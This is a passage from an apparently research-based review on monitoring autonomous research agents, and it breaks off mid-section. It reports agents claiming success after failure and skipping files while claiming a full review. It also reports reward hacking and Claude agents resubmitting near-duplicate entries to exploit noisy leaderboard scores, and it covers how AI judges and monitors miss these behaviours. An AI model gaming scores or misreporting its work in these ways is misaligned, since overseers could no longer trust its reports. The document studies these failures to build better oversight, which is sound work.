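The most direct comparison is *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a pilot experiment that the independent researchers Park and Choi published in July 2026. An agent edited a website to get as many sign-ups as possible. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary users would sign up, based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps needed to sign up and whether the page clearly invited users to do so. The agent didn't know the formula, and before each run the researchers confirmed that it couldn't reach the simulator.

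In each cycle, the agent made a change and explained why it would help. If the evaluator accepted the change, it went live. Otherwise the program restored the previous version and gave the agent the reason. Park and Choi kept the agent the same and varied only the evaluator. In one version, the agent's own report was enough for the change to be accepted. In another, a stronger model judged the change after reading the agent's summary, all the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decoration that makes pages heavier. In the third, the program kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

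Each version had three runs of six cycles, 54 cycles in all. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, or conversions.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 6 | Share of changes without gain accepted | Share of real improvements accepted | Peak conversions | Final conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
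| Outside measurement | 2.7 | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought none, so an evaluator could not use its claims to tell good changes from bad ones. The program used the outside measurement both to accept changes and to grade the evaluators. This guaranteed that the outside measurement would score perfectly and that the site in that version could never get worse. Only the results for the other two evaluators are therefore informative.

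One run with self-report shows how the loss happened. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which raised conversions from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104. It then added praise from users, an email field and a named testimonial. Conversions fell to 98, 97 and then 91, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

### Where the stronger judge went wrong

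Of the changes the stronger model accepted, 44% were harmful, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. For example, it accepted a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, but the larger page reduced conversions by 23. It also rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 conversions, on the grounds that they might have broken some links.

These percentages come from very few cases. The judge saw 18 changes and accepted nine, four of which were harmful. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 at random would have accepted four or fewer harmful changes about 32% of the time. The pilot therefore can't show whether the stronger model was better than chance.

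Park and Choi attribute the errors to missing information rather than poor judgment. The judge could work out the size of the page and the length of the text, but nothing in the files showed how the simulated users would respond to them. To test this explanation, they set a second task in which the files contained everything needed to judge success. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text.

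On this task, the stronger model accepted no false improvements. With self-report, half of the accepted changes still brought no gain, because nobody checked the agent's claims against the list. The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, since the useless changes in the second were harmless extras, while those accepted in the first did damage. Still, the same judge made frequent errors on the first task and none on the second, where it could see what counted as success.

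Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, found a similar effect in ordinary text in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source document. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it caught and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it.

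A poorly informed judge can also do harm if the agent acts on its advice. In one of the tests, a model had to follow a set of constraints and initially satisfied 84% of them. After it revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task, it satisfied only 70%. When it was told to revise without any feedback, it satisfied 87%. Advice from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the percentage nearly as much as advice from the judge that had not seen the task. The same could happen to a research agent that changes direction whenever a poorly informed monitor reports a stall.

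### How far the pilot can be trusted

The final results in the pilot were better with the outside measurement, but three runs per version can't establish a reliable ranking. Park and Choi also tested only one agent model. In a further variant, the agent could see whether the program had accepted each change but not how many conversions the change had gained or lost. The final result averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122), close to the 113.0 (range 92 to 130) with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from refusing bad changes rather than from giving the agent better information, although three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

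The simulator may also have been unfair to the judge. Testimonials might persuade real visitors, but in the simulator they could only make the page longer and heavier, so a judge who understood real customers very well could have failed this test. Park and Choi reply that most ideas that experts find plausible also fail to help in large online experiments, about two thirds by some reports. That supports the general point, but not the specific error rates.

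The researchers also changed their definition of false progress after registering their plans. The original definition counted an accepted change as false progress only if it left conversions exactly the same. Under that definition, all three evaluators would have scored zero, because every useless change they accepted in the main task was harmful. Counting harmful changes is more sensible, but the headline comparison depends on the revision. The researchers disclosed the revision and reported the results under both definitions.

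The outside measurement was also flawed. When the agent removed email verification, conversions rose by 7 and the simulator counted this as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The pilot scored this rejection as a mistake, though many website owners would agree with it. Excluding this case, the stronger model wrongly rejected two of seven improvements instead of three of eight.

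The measurement was also instant and free of noise. A real metric would sometimes rise by chance, so an agent could get a useless change accepted by submitting it repeatedly.

The experiment was prompted by an earlier case in which an agent ran on a real consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own work. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It could count even an observation that the site was stagnating as a new analysis, and therefore as progress. This was a single case without a control group, but it shows that the failure can also happen outside the simulator.

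### A better score and a worse model

An evaluator who sees the true score can still choose badly if that score is an average. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions where little land burns. Lowering its predictions overall was an easy fix, but it made them worse in places that do burn, such as boreal forests.

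In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea.

| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score | Outside judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The global scores differ by only 0.0007, which is within evaluation noise, while the boreal scores differ by 0.082. An agent that kept the version with the highest global score would have chosen the one that damaged the boreal forecasts.

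The judge that chose the gentler version ran as a separate process and received the results for each region. It used the same language model as the agent, so its advantage can't have come from greater ability. The advantage could have come from having different evidence or from not having produced the candidates, but the run can't separate these two explanations.

Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clear example and leave open how often such a judge would change the outcome. In another run, the judge refused to let the agent stop and made it try more combinations, but the final answer was still the original model. Their strongest evidence therefore shows that an average can hide serious damage, but it does not show that outside judges generally improve research.

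### Reports of success after failure

False claims of success are common even when the agent isn't deciding what to keep. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled customer-service requests. A program compared the final state of the database with the customer's request. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and about 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had done the job.

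In the telecom tasks, the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer could also check the result in these tasks, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. However, telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and its tasks also differed in other ways.

Advani then asked five language models to act as judges and detect the false claims. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 50%. No judge exceeded 65% under any of the prompts, even with a full specification of the task. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and the best result came from a judge that read the conversation without its last message.

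Lack of information may not fully explain why judges fail, since these judges had the record of the agent's tool calls and still did poorly. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones might read the records more carefully.

Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases reached 83% on tasks they had not seen in training. An overseer who reviewed the 10% of runs that such a classifier rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, although half of the classifier's alarms would be false. The classifier learned from thousands of runs whose true outcomes had been measured externally, and an overseer of open research would rarely have enough verified outcomes to train one. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the best averaged about 70%.

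Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review every file in a collection. The files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as opened if the agent read a single distinctive line. Even so, the agents left files unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

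Agents may also exploit the evaluator. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found spontaneous reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at kernel tasks, which require a specific piece of working code.

### Checking a report against the run's record

Some false claims contradict evidence that the agent left behind. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find such claims. Their research system saves each question, result and version of the code in an organized record. They took 50 claims from the system's account of a project on variable stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked a language model to find the altered ones.

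The auditor was scored with F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of altered claims it caught. An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67, and a perfect one would score 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but 0.268 with only the report, so without the record it must have missed most of the altered claims.

The organization of the record also mattered. The auditors did worse with the files of two other research agents, even though those files usually contained the evidence. In one case, the report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the summary referred to.

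Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and only 1 of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the full record and an agent to help them search it, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. The difference is large, although the groups were very small.

All these errors were discrepancies between a report and its record. A report that accurately described a flawed experiment would pass the same audit, but the audit can expose some flaws in the research itself. In one case, an auditor found that the research agent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, so the researchers restored an earlier checkpoint and repeated the work from there.

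### Confidence during a run

The tests so far concern finished changes or reports. A learning signal tracks an agent while it works, so an overseer also needs to know whether the agent's assessments are informative before the work is finished.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the probability that agents built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average probability of 77%, but only 22% of the solutions were correct. The other two models were also overconfident.

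Confidence usually fell during the work, but a larger drop was not a reliable sign of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so an overseer who treated a large drop as a warning would have been slightly more likely to interrupt the successful runs. For the other two models, the size of the drop had no clear relationship to the outcome.

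In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models control an agent in a simulated home and report after every action whether it had brought progress, no change or a setback. They checked these reports against the true state of the simulation. The simulator sometimes disrupted the task, for example by making the agent drop an object.

The models recognized real progress fairly well but often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, and they missed many setbacks. One agent needed to eat bread but ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. Late in their tasks, the models overestimated their completion by 11 to 22 percentage points.

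These errors affected later judgments. After a false report of progress, the models became more confident of eventual success, though the increase was smaller than after real progress. Correct reports still tended to come with higher confidence than incorrect ones. But for judgments about single steps, how well confidence separated correct from incorrect judgments varied by model, from moderately well to barely better than chance.

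Household tasks are very different from research, but Progression of States relies on the same kind of judgment, and similar mistakes would stop its alarm from going off.

### A learning signal from the agent's own text

None of these experiments measured learning progress, but the sign-up run described earlier shows what could go wrong. Before each of its six changes, the agent predicted that conversions would rise. Suppose an overseer had scored those predictions against two records of the results.

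| Source of the results | Errors in first three predictions | Errors in last three predictions | Apparent learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Outside measurement | 0% | 100% | −100 points |

Going by its own report, the agent appears to have mastered its subject, but the outside measurement shows its predictions suddenly failing after the third change. Six predictions are too few to rule out chance, and the later changes may have been harder to predict. Still, the outside measurement gives the overseer a reason to investigate, which the agent's report does not.

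The agent's text is still useful in such a signal because it can supply the forecasts. An auditor can also use it to find contradictions and repeated failures, and can check many of its claims against the record. But the agent should record each forecast before the experiment, and the result should come from a source the agent can't alter. If the agent writes both the forecast and the result, a fall in forecasting error could mean that it has learned to predict its experiments, or only that its reports have come to match its expectations.

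Outside results don't fix a bad metric, because an agent can make real learning progress on a bad metric. It might learn that removing email verification raises sign-ups, or that lowering predicted fire overall raises the global score. To see the damage, the overseer would need the number of verified accounts in the first case and the score for each region in the second.

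## Records of real research runs, and how luck raises a best score

The outside measurement in the sign-up simulator had no noise, but real research scores are noisy. When an agent keeps only its best score, that score includes some luck. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Several groups have published records of long research runs, and in some of those runs the agents exploited the effect on purpose.

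### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent tests a series of designs that each have a true accuracy of 74%. Their measured scores vary by chance around that value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of 10 scores is about 1.5σ above the true accuracy, and the best of 200 is about 2.7σ above it. After 200 experiments, the agent would therefore report about 76.7%, even though the designs have not improved.

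A chart of the best score so far also keeps rising. After *t* experiments, each of the *t* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/*t*. The expected number of records in *n* experiments is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

| Experiments | Expected best score | Expected records, counting the first score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 75.5% | 2.9 |
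| 50 | 76.2% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 76.7% | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 7.5 |

The steps become rarer as the run goes on. Chance adds about 0.7 records between the 10th and 20th experiments, and about the same number between the 100th and 200th. The chart would show quick early gains followed by diminishing returns, as it would for a successful research project.

In practice, designs differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s*, the best of 10 appears to beat the average design by about 1.5 × √(*s*² + σ²), and a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) of that lead is real. With *s* = 1 point and σ = 2 points, the winner appears 3.4 points better than average but is actually only 0.7 points better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this standard result to language models that revise their own instructions.

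Retesting the winner on fresh data corrects its inflated score, because the luck in the first score doesn't carry over. If all the designs are really at 74%, the winner that scored 76.7% will average 74% when the agent trains it again with new random seeds. A single retest still has a standard deviation of 1 point, but the average of four has a standard deviation of half a point, which is small enough to expose a false gain of 2.7 points. The agent must report the retest whatever the result, because if it can keep retesting until a good score appears, luck will inflate that score too.

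The right retest depends on the source of the noise. New seeds are enough if the luck came from random choices in training. But if a small test set happened to suit the design, the design will probably score well on the same questions again after retraining, so the retest needs new questions. A lucky seed can also produce a saved model that really is better than others from the same recipe. That model would score well on new questions too, even though the recipe is no better than before.

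A lucky score can also keep a run from accepting a better design. Suppose the current champion has a true accuracy of 74% but a recorded score of 76%. A new design with a true accuracy of 75% must score above 76% to replace it, which happens only 16% of the time. A plateau on the chart may therefore mean that an early lucky score is blocking real improvements.

### Loops that overstate their own gains

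Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model saw some of its failures and wrote four new versions. The program scored them on the same small set of questions each round and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that played no part in the selection.

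After 20 rounds with a selection set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Sampling error explains much of the difference, since a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 11 points on 16 questions and 3 points on 256.

The loops' reported gains were also too high when there was little left to improve. In one test, a newer model started with instructions that were already good and used 16 questions for selection. The average reported gain was 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Each average covers only four runs, but reported gains were also much too high in a second group of runs.

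Hu and Tang corrected the reported gain by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

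However, more accurate reporting didn't make the loops better at finding improvements. One variant chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Its final held-out gains were 1.6 points below those of the simple rule, with a standard error of 1.2. Splitting the questions makes it less likely that a version is accepted by luck, but it leaves fewer questions for identifying good versions. Larger selection sets raised the real gains on a task of sorting questions into categories, but not on school mathematics.

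### Test sets that withstand repeated use

Fresh data eventually run out, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse a test set safely. Reuse is risky because the agent learns something about the particular examples in the set from every score. After enough scores, it can fit its design to those examples, as agents did when they worked out correct answers from a scoring service.

Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015. The agent develops its model on training data and then submits it. If the training and holdout scores agree to within a threshold, the system returns only the training score, which gives almost no new information about the holdout. If they differ by more, the system returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. The threshold is also slightly random, so the agent can't learn about the holdout by finding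 the exact point at which the answer changes.

In the same year, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder for competitions in which people submit models repeatedly. The leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and then shows a rounded score. Otherwise the competitor sees the old best score again and can't learn anything from small fluctuations.

A larger step prevents more false improvements but also rejects more real ones. Suppose 200 equally good designs receive independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the step is 3 points. The leaderboard would have about a 40% chance of showing any false improvements, whereas a simple keep-the-best rule would show about five after the first score. But a design that really is 1 point better than the current one would have only an 8% chance of acceptance, so a research agent that makes progress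 through many small improvements would get little credit.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version on research agents built on Claude. The agent learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On held-out data from all eight datasets, its final models matched or slightly outperformed those of an agent that saw full scores. The agents apparently made little use of the exact scores.

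This version has no minimum step, so a lucky score can still become the new best, but it limits how far that score can be from the model's true accuracy. When an agent receives only yes-or-no answers, the test data can influence it only through the sequence of those answers. If the agent submits 50 models, about 14 million possible sequences lead to a seventh improvement, but the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this number. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence overall, the first model's score is within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy and the seventh's is within 4.7.

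Bertran and colleagues also found a way to check a result after the fact. One agent summarized a successful strategy in a few dozen words, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it using only the summary and the training data. This should work for a good strategy but not for a model fitted to the quirks of the test set. With summaries of 32 tokens, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original performance in 38 of 41 cases.

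The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. Of 102 models that set new records, 38 had validation results more than 10% better than their held-out results. The reproduction test flagged all 38, along with 6 of the other 64. The test works well for blatant overfitting, but ordinary luck is much harder to catch this way, because a fall from 76.7% to 74% is a relative loss of under 4% and would pass the 5% test.

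### How many of autoresearch's gains could be luck?

Counting records gives a rough check on published runs. Karpathy (2026) describes autoresearch as a way to leave an agent experimenting on a small language model overnight and read a log of the results in the morning. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and it did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.

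If no change had any effect, 700 experiments would produce about 7 records, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Most changes to a working program make it worse, which would lower that number. Luck alone is therefore a very poor explanation for 20 improvements, although a few of them could still be lucky.

A test on a different model provides better evidence. Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. The agent had chosen the changes by their performance on a smaller model, so lucky results there couldn't have produced the gain. The test doesn't show which changes helped, because Karpathy applied them together.

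O'Reilly published one user's account of a smaller run. The agent completed 37 experiments, not counting three that crashed, and kept nine changes. Luck alone would produce about four record scores in that many experiments. The agent lowered the model's error measure by 5.9% and its memory use from 44 gigabytes to 17, but it found nothing worth keeping in experiments 30 to 38.

The user read the logs and found that a linter, a program that tidies code, was changing one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent checked its recorded changes but not the file that ran, and the results looked plausible, so it carried on for about four hours. The user investigated only because of the plateau. A record of forecasts might have helped locate the fault, since the agent's changes to that learning rate would have had no effect, whatever the agent predicted.

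Other records suggest that agents can do a lot of useful tuning while producing few new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect released logs of about 10,000 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they needed human advances to keep improving. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could spend hours on the same group of settings. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, only 3 of 252 best solutions counted as new approaches.

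Reporting only the best run also hides differences in reliability. Li and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score but by only 0.122 in best-of-three score. These solutions did achieve their scores, so this differs from the illusion described above. But someone who saw only the best runs would overestimate how well a weaker model is likely to do next time.

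### Anthropic's automated researcher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a harder problem, which was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

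This is a very large improvement, but it isn't a clean measurement, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation, so gains from luck carried over from each generation to the next. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

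Wen and colleagues therefore moved two of the ideas to other datasets, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. Luck on the chat data can't explain success on mathematics, so the agents must have found something real. It is unclear how much of the 0.97 would remain on fresh chat data.

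The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough. The method may also have depended on features of the small models and the original dataset.

One agent used a kind of learning progress in its solution. Its method recorded how much the model's loss on each training example fell between the first and last time the model saw that example. When the loss hardly fell, the method treated the label as probably wrong and gave it less weight. The method reached a PGR of 0.62, well above the human baseline but below several of the agents' other methods. The agent measured the progress of the model it was training, and nobody measured the agent's own progress.

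### Agents that bought lottery tickets

In 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, published three case studies of research runs. A run typically used four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A program scored every submission and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's work. In all these runs, luck could raise the best score even if no agent tried to exploit it, and in two of the case studies agents exploited it deliberately.

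The researchers used check-ins to find out what the agents were doing. They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. The working agent never saw these questions. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's stated goal and actual behavior matched what the researchers wanted.

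In one run, the agents had to teach a model to associate sets of concepts, such as a color, an animal and a shape, without damaging its other abilities. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had decided that the public score was useless and used the held-out score to guide its work instead.

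A third agent concluded that the held-out score was "noise-dominated" among its best designs, then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. At a check-in, it described these as independent draws and said it was submitting them because "the finalist takes my maximum". It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

In another run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and language models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a high score.

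The researchers first intervened by asking for new ideas. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no gain, and went back to resubmitting. The researchers then changed how the score was calculated. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a simulated debate, ran debates to study it, and decided the debate results were noisy too. They also tried the researcher's own draft, but dropped it when it scored poorly.

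A repeat with a different Claude model produced much the same behavior. The check-ins showed some real work in this second run, which the researchers had dismissed as worthless. After a restart cleared its context, one agent stopped resubmitting and began to collect data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

The most productive run came about by accident. The agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training, and their first attempts got the highest possible score. Because they could not raise their leaderboard score any further, they designed harder tests, improved their methods against them, and reached a correct and useful result. The agents in a repeat of this run did the same.

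These runs can't confirm the researchers' suspicion that research agents do better without a score to maximize. The successful run also had a different task, whose results were easier to check than the quality of a persuasive blog post. The repeat of the blog run changed the model, run length, number of agents and interventions all at once, so it can't show which of these matter. Three chosen cases also can't show how often such behavior occurs. A controlled test would give the same agents the same task several times and change only whether the winner is chosen by the best single score or by the best score on a fresh retest.

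The check-ins have a similar weakness. The researchers found misconduct by looking where the ratings dropped, so nobody knows how much took place while the ratings stayed high. An agent can also lie in a check-in, and a question about competition may lead the agent to its answer. The pattern of submissions is stronger evidence here, because the log shows ten near-duplicates in a row whatever the agent says about them.

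### Knowing that the score is noise

Arcadia's agents had already worked out that the variation was noise, unlike the agent in front of the noisy TV. They continued because the leaderboard counted their best result, even if it came from luck.

The agents judged the odds correctly, unlike a learning rule with the gambling pathology, which treats a lucky jackpot as evidence that a bad action is good. Going from 10 draws to 20 raises the expected best score by a further 0.33σ, so resubmitting is a sensible way to win if it carries no penalty and can't lower an agent's rank. In the repeat of the blog run, one agent described an identical resubmission as having almost no downside.

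A learning-progress signal would be about zero for both the agent at the TV and Arcadia's agents. It could therefore help show that an agent had stopped learning, but not whether the agent knew it had.

The remedy depends on whether the agent knows that its gains come from luck. Information or a better intrinsic reward could help an agent that mistakes noise for discovery. Neither would help Arcadia's agents, which already had the information and ignored requests to stop, so the rule for winning would have to change. If the leaderboard showed the average score of all near-identical submissions, submitting another one would not raise that score on average.

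An agent may chase lucky scores even when it has been told the real goal. One programmer asked Claude Fable to write an algorithm that redraws images using polygons, and told it that the real goal was performance on a hidden test set. The agent could make 20 submissions for scoring on other images, and it used the last 13 on variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. Lucky scores were of little use for the stated goal, so the agent either misunderstood the task or was following a habit, and one informal account isn't enough to tell which.

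### Research without a score to climb

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents without a leaderboard. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

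They ran shadow evaluations on two papers, one about the personalities of language models and the other about detecting changes in tabular data. For each, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate computing resources for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without engineering help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

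The agents began with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but discarded them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work.

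Noise can also cause this kind of damage. Suppose an idea's real benefit equals the standard error of a small test, and the agent requires a gain of two standard errors. The agent will reject the idea 84% of the time. If it tries six such ideas, it will reject all of them about 35% of the time and may conclude that nothing works. These agents seem to have given up too early, unlike a loop that keeps the best score, which accepts too much because of luck.

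Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, although 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would select favorable results. In one case, a statistical error seemed to overturn the agent's negative conclusion, but the agent found and corrected the error. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. These findings contrast sharply with Arcadia's blog run, but the tasks, instructions and forms of review all differed, so the missing leaderboard may not explain the contrast.

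Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged negative conclusions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software repeated most of the failures on one question, so those failures weren't peculiar to one model. All the models date from mid-2026.

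The agents had a warning that they were making no progress. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing the work behind it, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither returned to exploration, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

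It is hard to judge how good that warning was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have rejected them too. Showing that the verdicts track research quality would require runs in which some of the papers deserved acceptance.

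## Building a monitor from these signals: a worked design and its limits

An overseer could combine several of these findings in one monitor. Researchers have tested some parts of the design below, but no study has yet tested the whole. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is given.

The monitor would measure how much the record of a run helps to predict its next result. If an agent learned something about its problem from its first 50 experiments, a forecaster who has read the record of them should predict the result of the 51st better than one who hasn't.

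### How the monitor would work

Before each experiment, the agent writes an entry in a log that it can add to but not edit. The entry describes the planned change and forecasts the result by assigning probabilities to score bins half a percentage point wide. Existing research loops would need little adjustment. Safdar and Saadeldin already required their agent to log each experiment in a fixed template before submitting it, and to end its turn as soon as it had submitted the job.

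A separate language model, the observer, then forecasts the same result twice. Both times it reads the task description, the current best design with its average score over several retests, the proposed code change, and an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. For one forecast, it also reads the log of earlier experiments. It never sees the agent's forecast. Because its weights stay fixed, any difference between its two forecasts must come from the log or from randomness in its answers. The overseer can reduce that randomness by averaging several answers.

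The result comes from an outside measurement, since an agent may report progress in every cycle, as it did in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* The monitor then computes

gain = log₂ [*p*(with log) / *p*(without log)],

where each *p* is the probability that the observer gave to the bin containing the actual result. If that bin got 20% with the log and 5% without it, the gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the log misled the observer and the probabilities were the other way round, the gain is −2 bits. Progress over a stretch of the run is the average gain per experiment.

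The agent's own forecast can also be compared with the forecast of the observer who has the log. If the observer regularly predicts better, the log probably contains lessons that the agent isn't using.

### Forecasts as codes

Statisticians call this way of scoring forecasts prequential, short for "predictive sequential", a term from Dawid's 1984 work. Each forecast may use only the results that came before it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the accumulated logarithmic loss equals the number of bits needed to encode the results using the forecasts. The total gain is therefore the number of bits saved by using the log to describe what happened next.

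*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied the same kind of code to neural networks and interpreted the extra bits used during training as information the network had learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a measure much like the simple estimate of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues used. It takes the loss on each example before the network learns from it, subtracts the final model's loss on fresh test data, and adds up the differences. For random labels the expected total is zero, because nothing the network memorizes helps with new examples. The total can be negative if training makes the network worse.

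Both measures can be computed only after training ends, so the monitor instead compares the observer's forecasts with and without the log, which is possible from the second experiment onward. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a network may first learn the format of the answers, producing a burst of apparent learning before it acquires any real skill. An observer could likewise learn from the log that scores on this task usually fall between 60% and 80%. Giving the observer the current score for both forecasts removes most of that effect.

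### A run of eighty experiments

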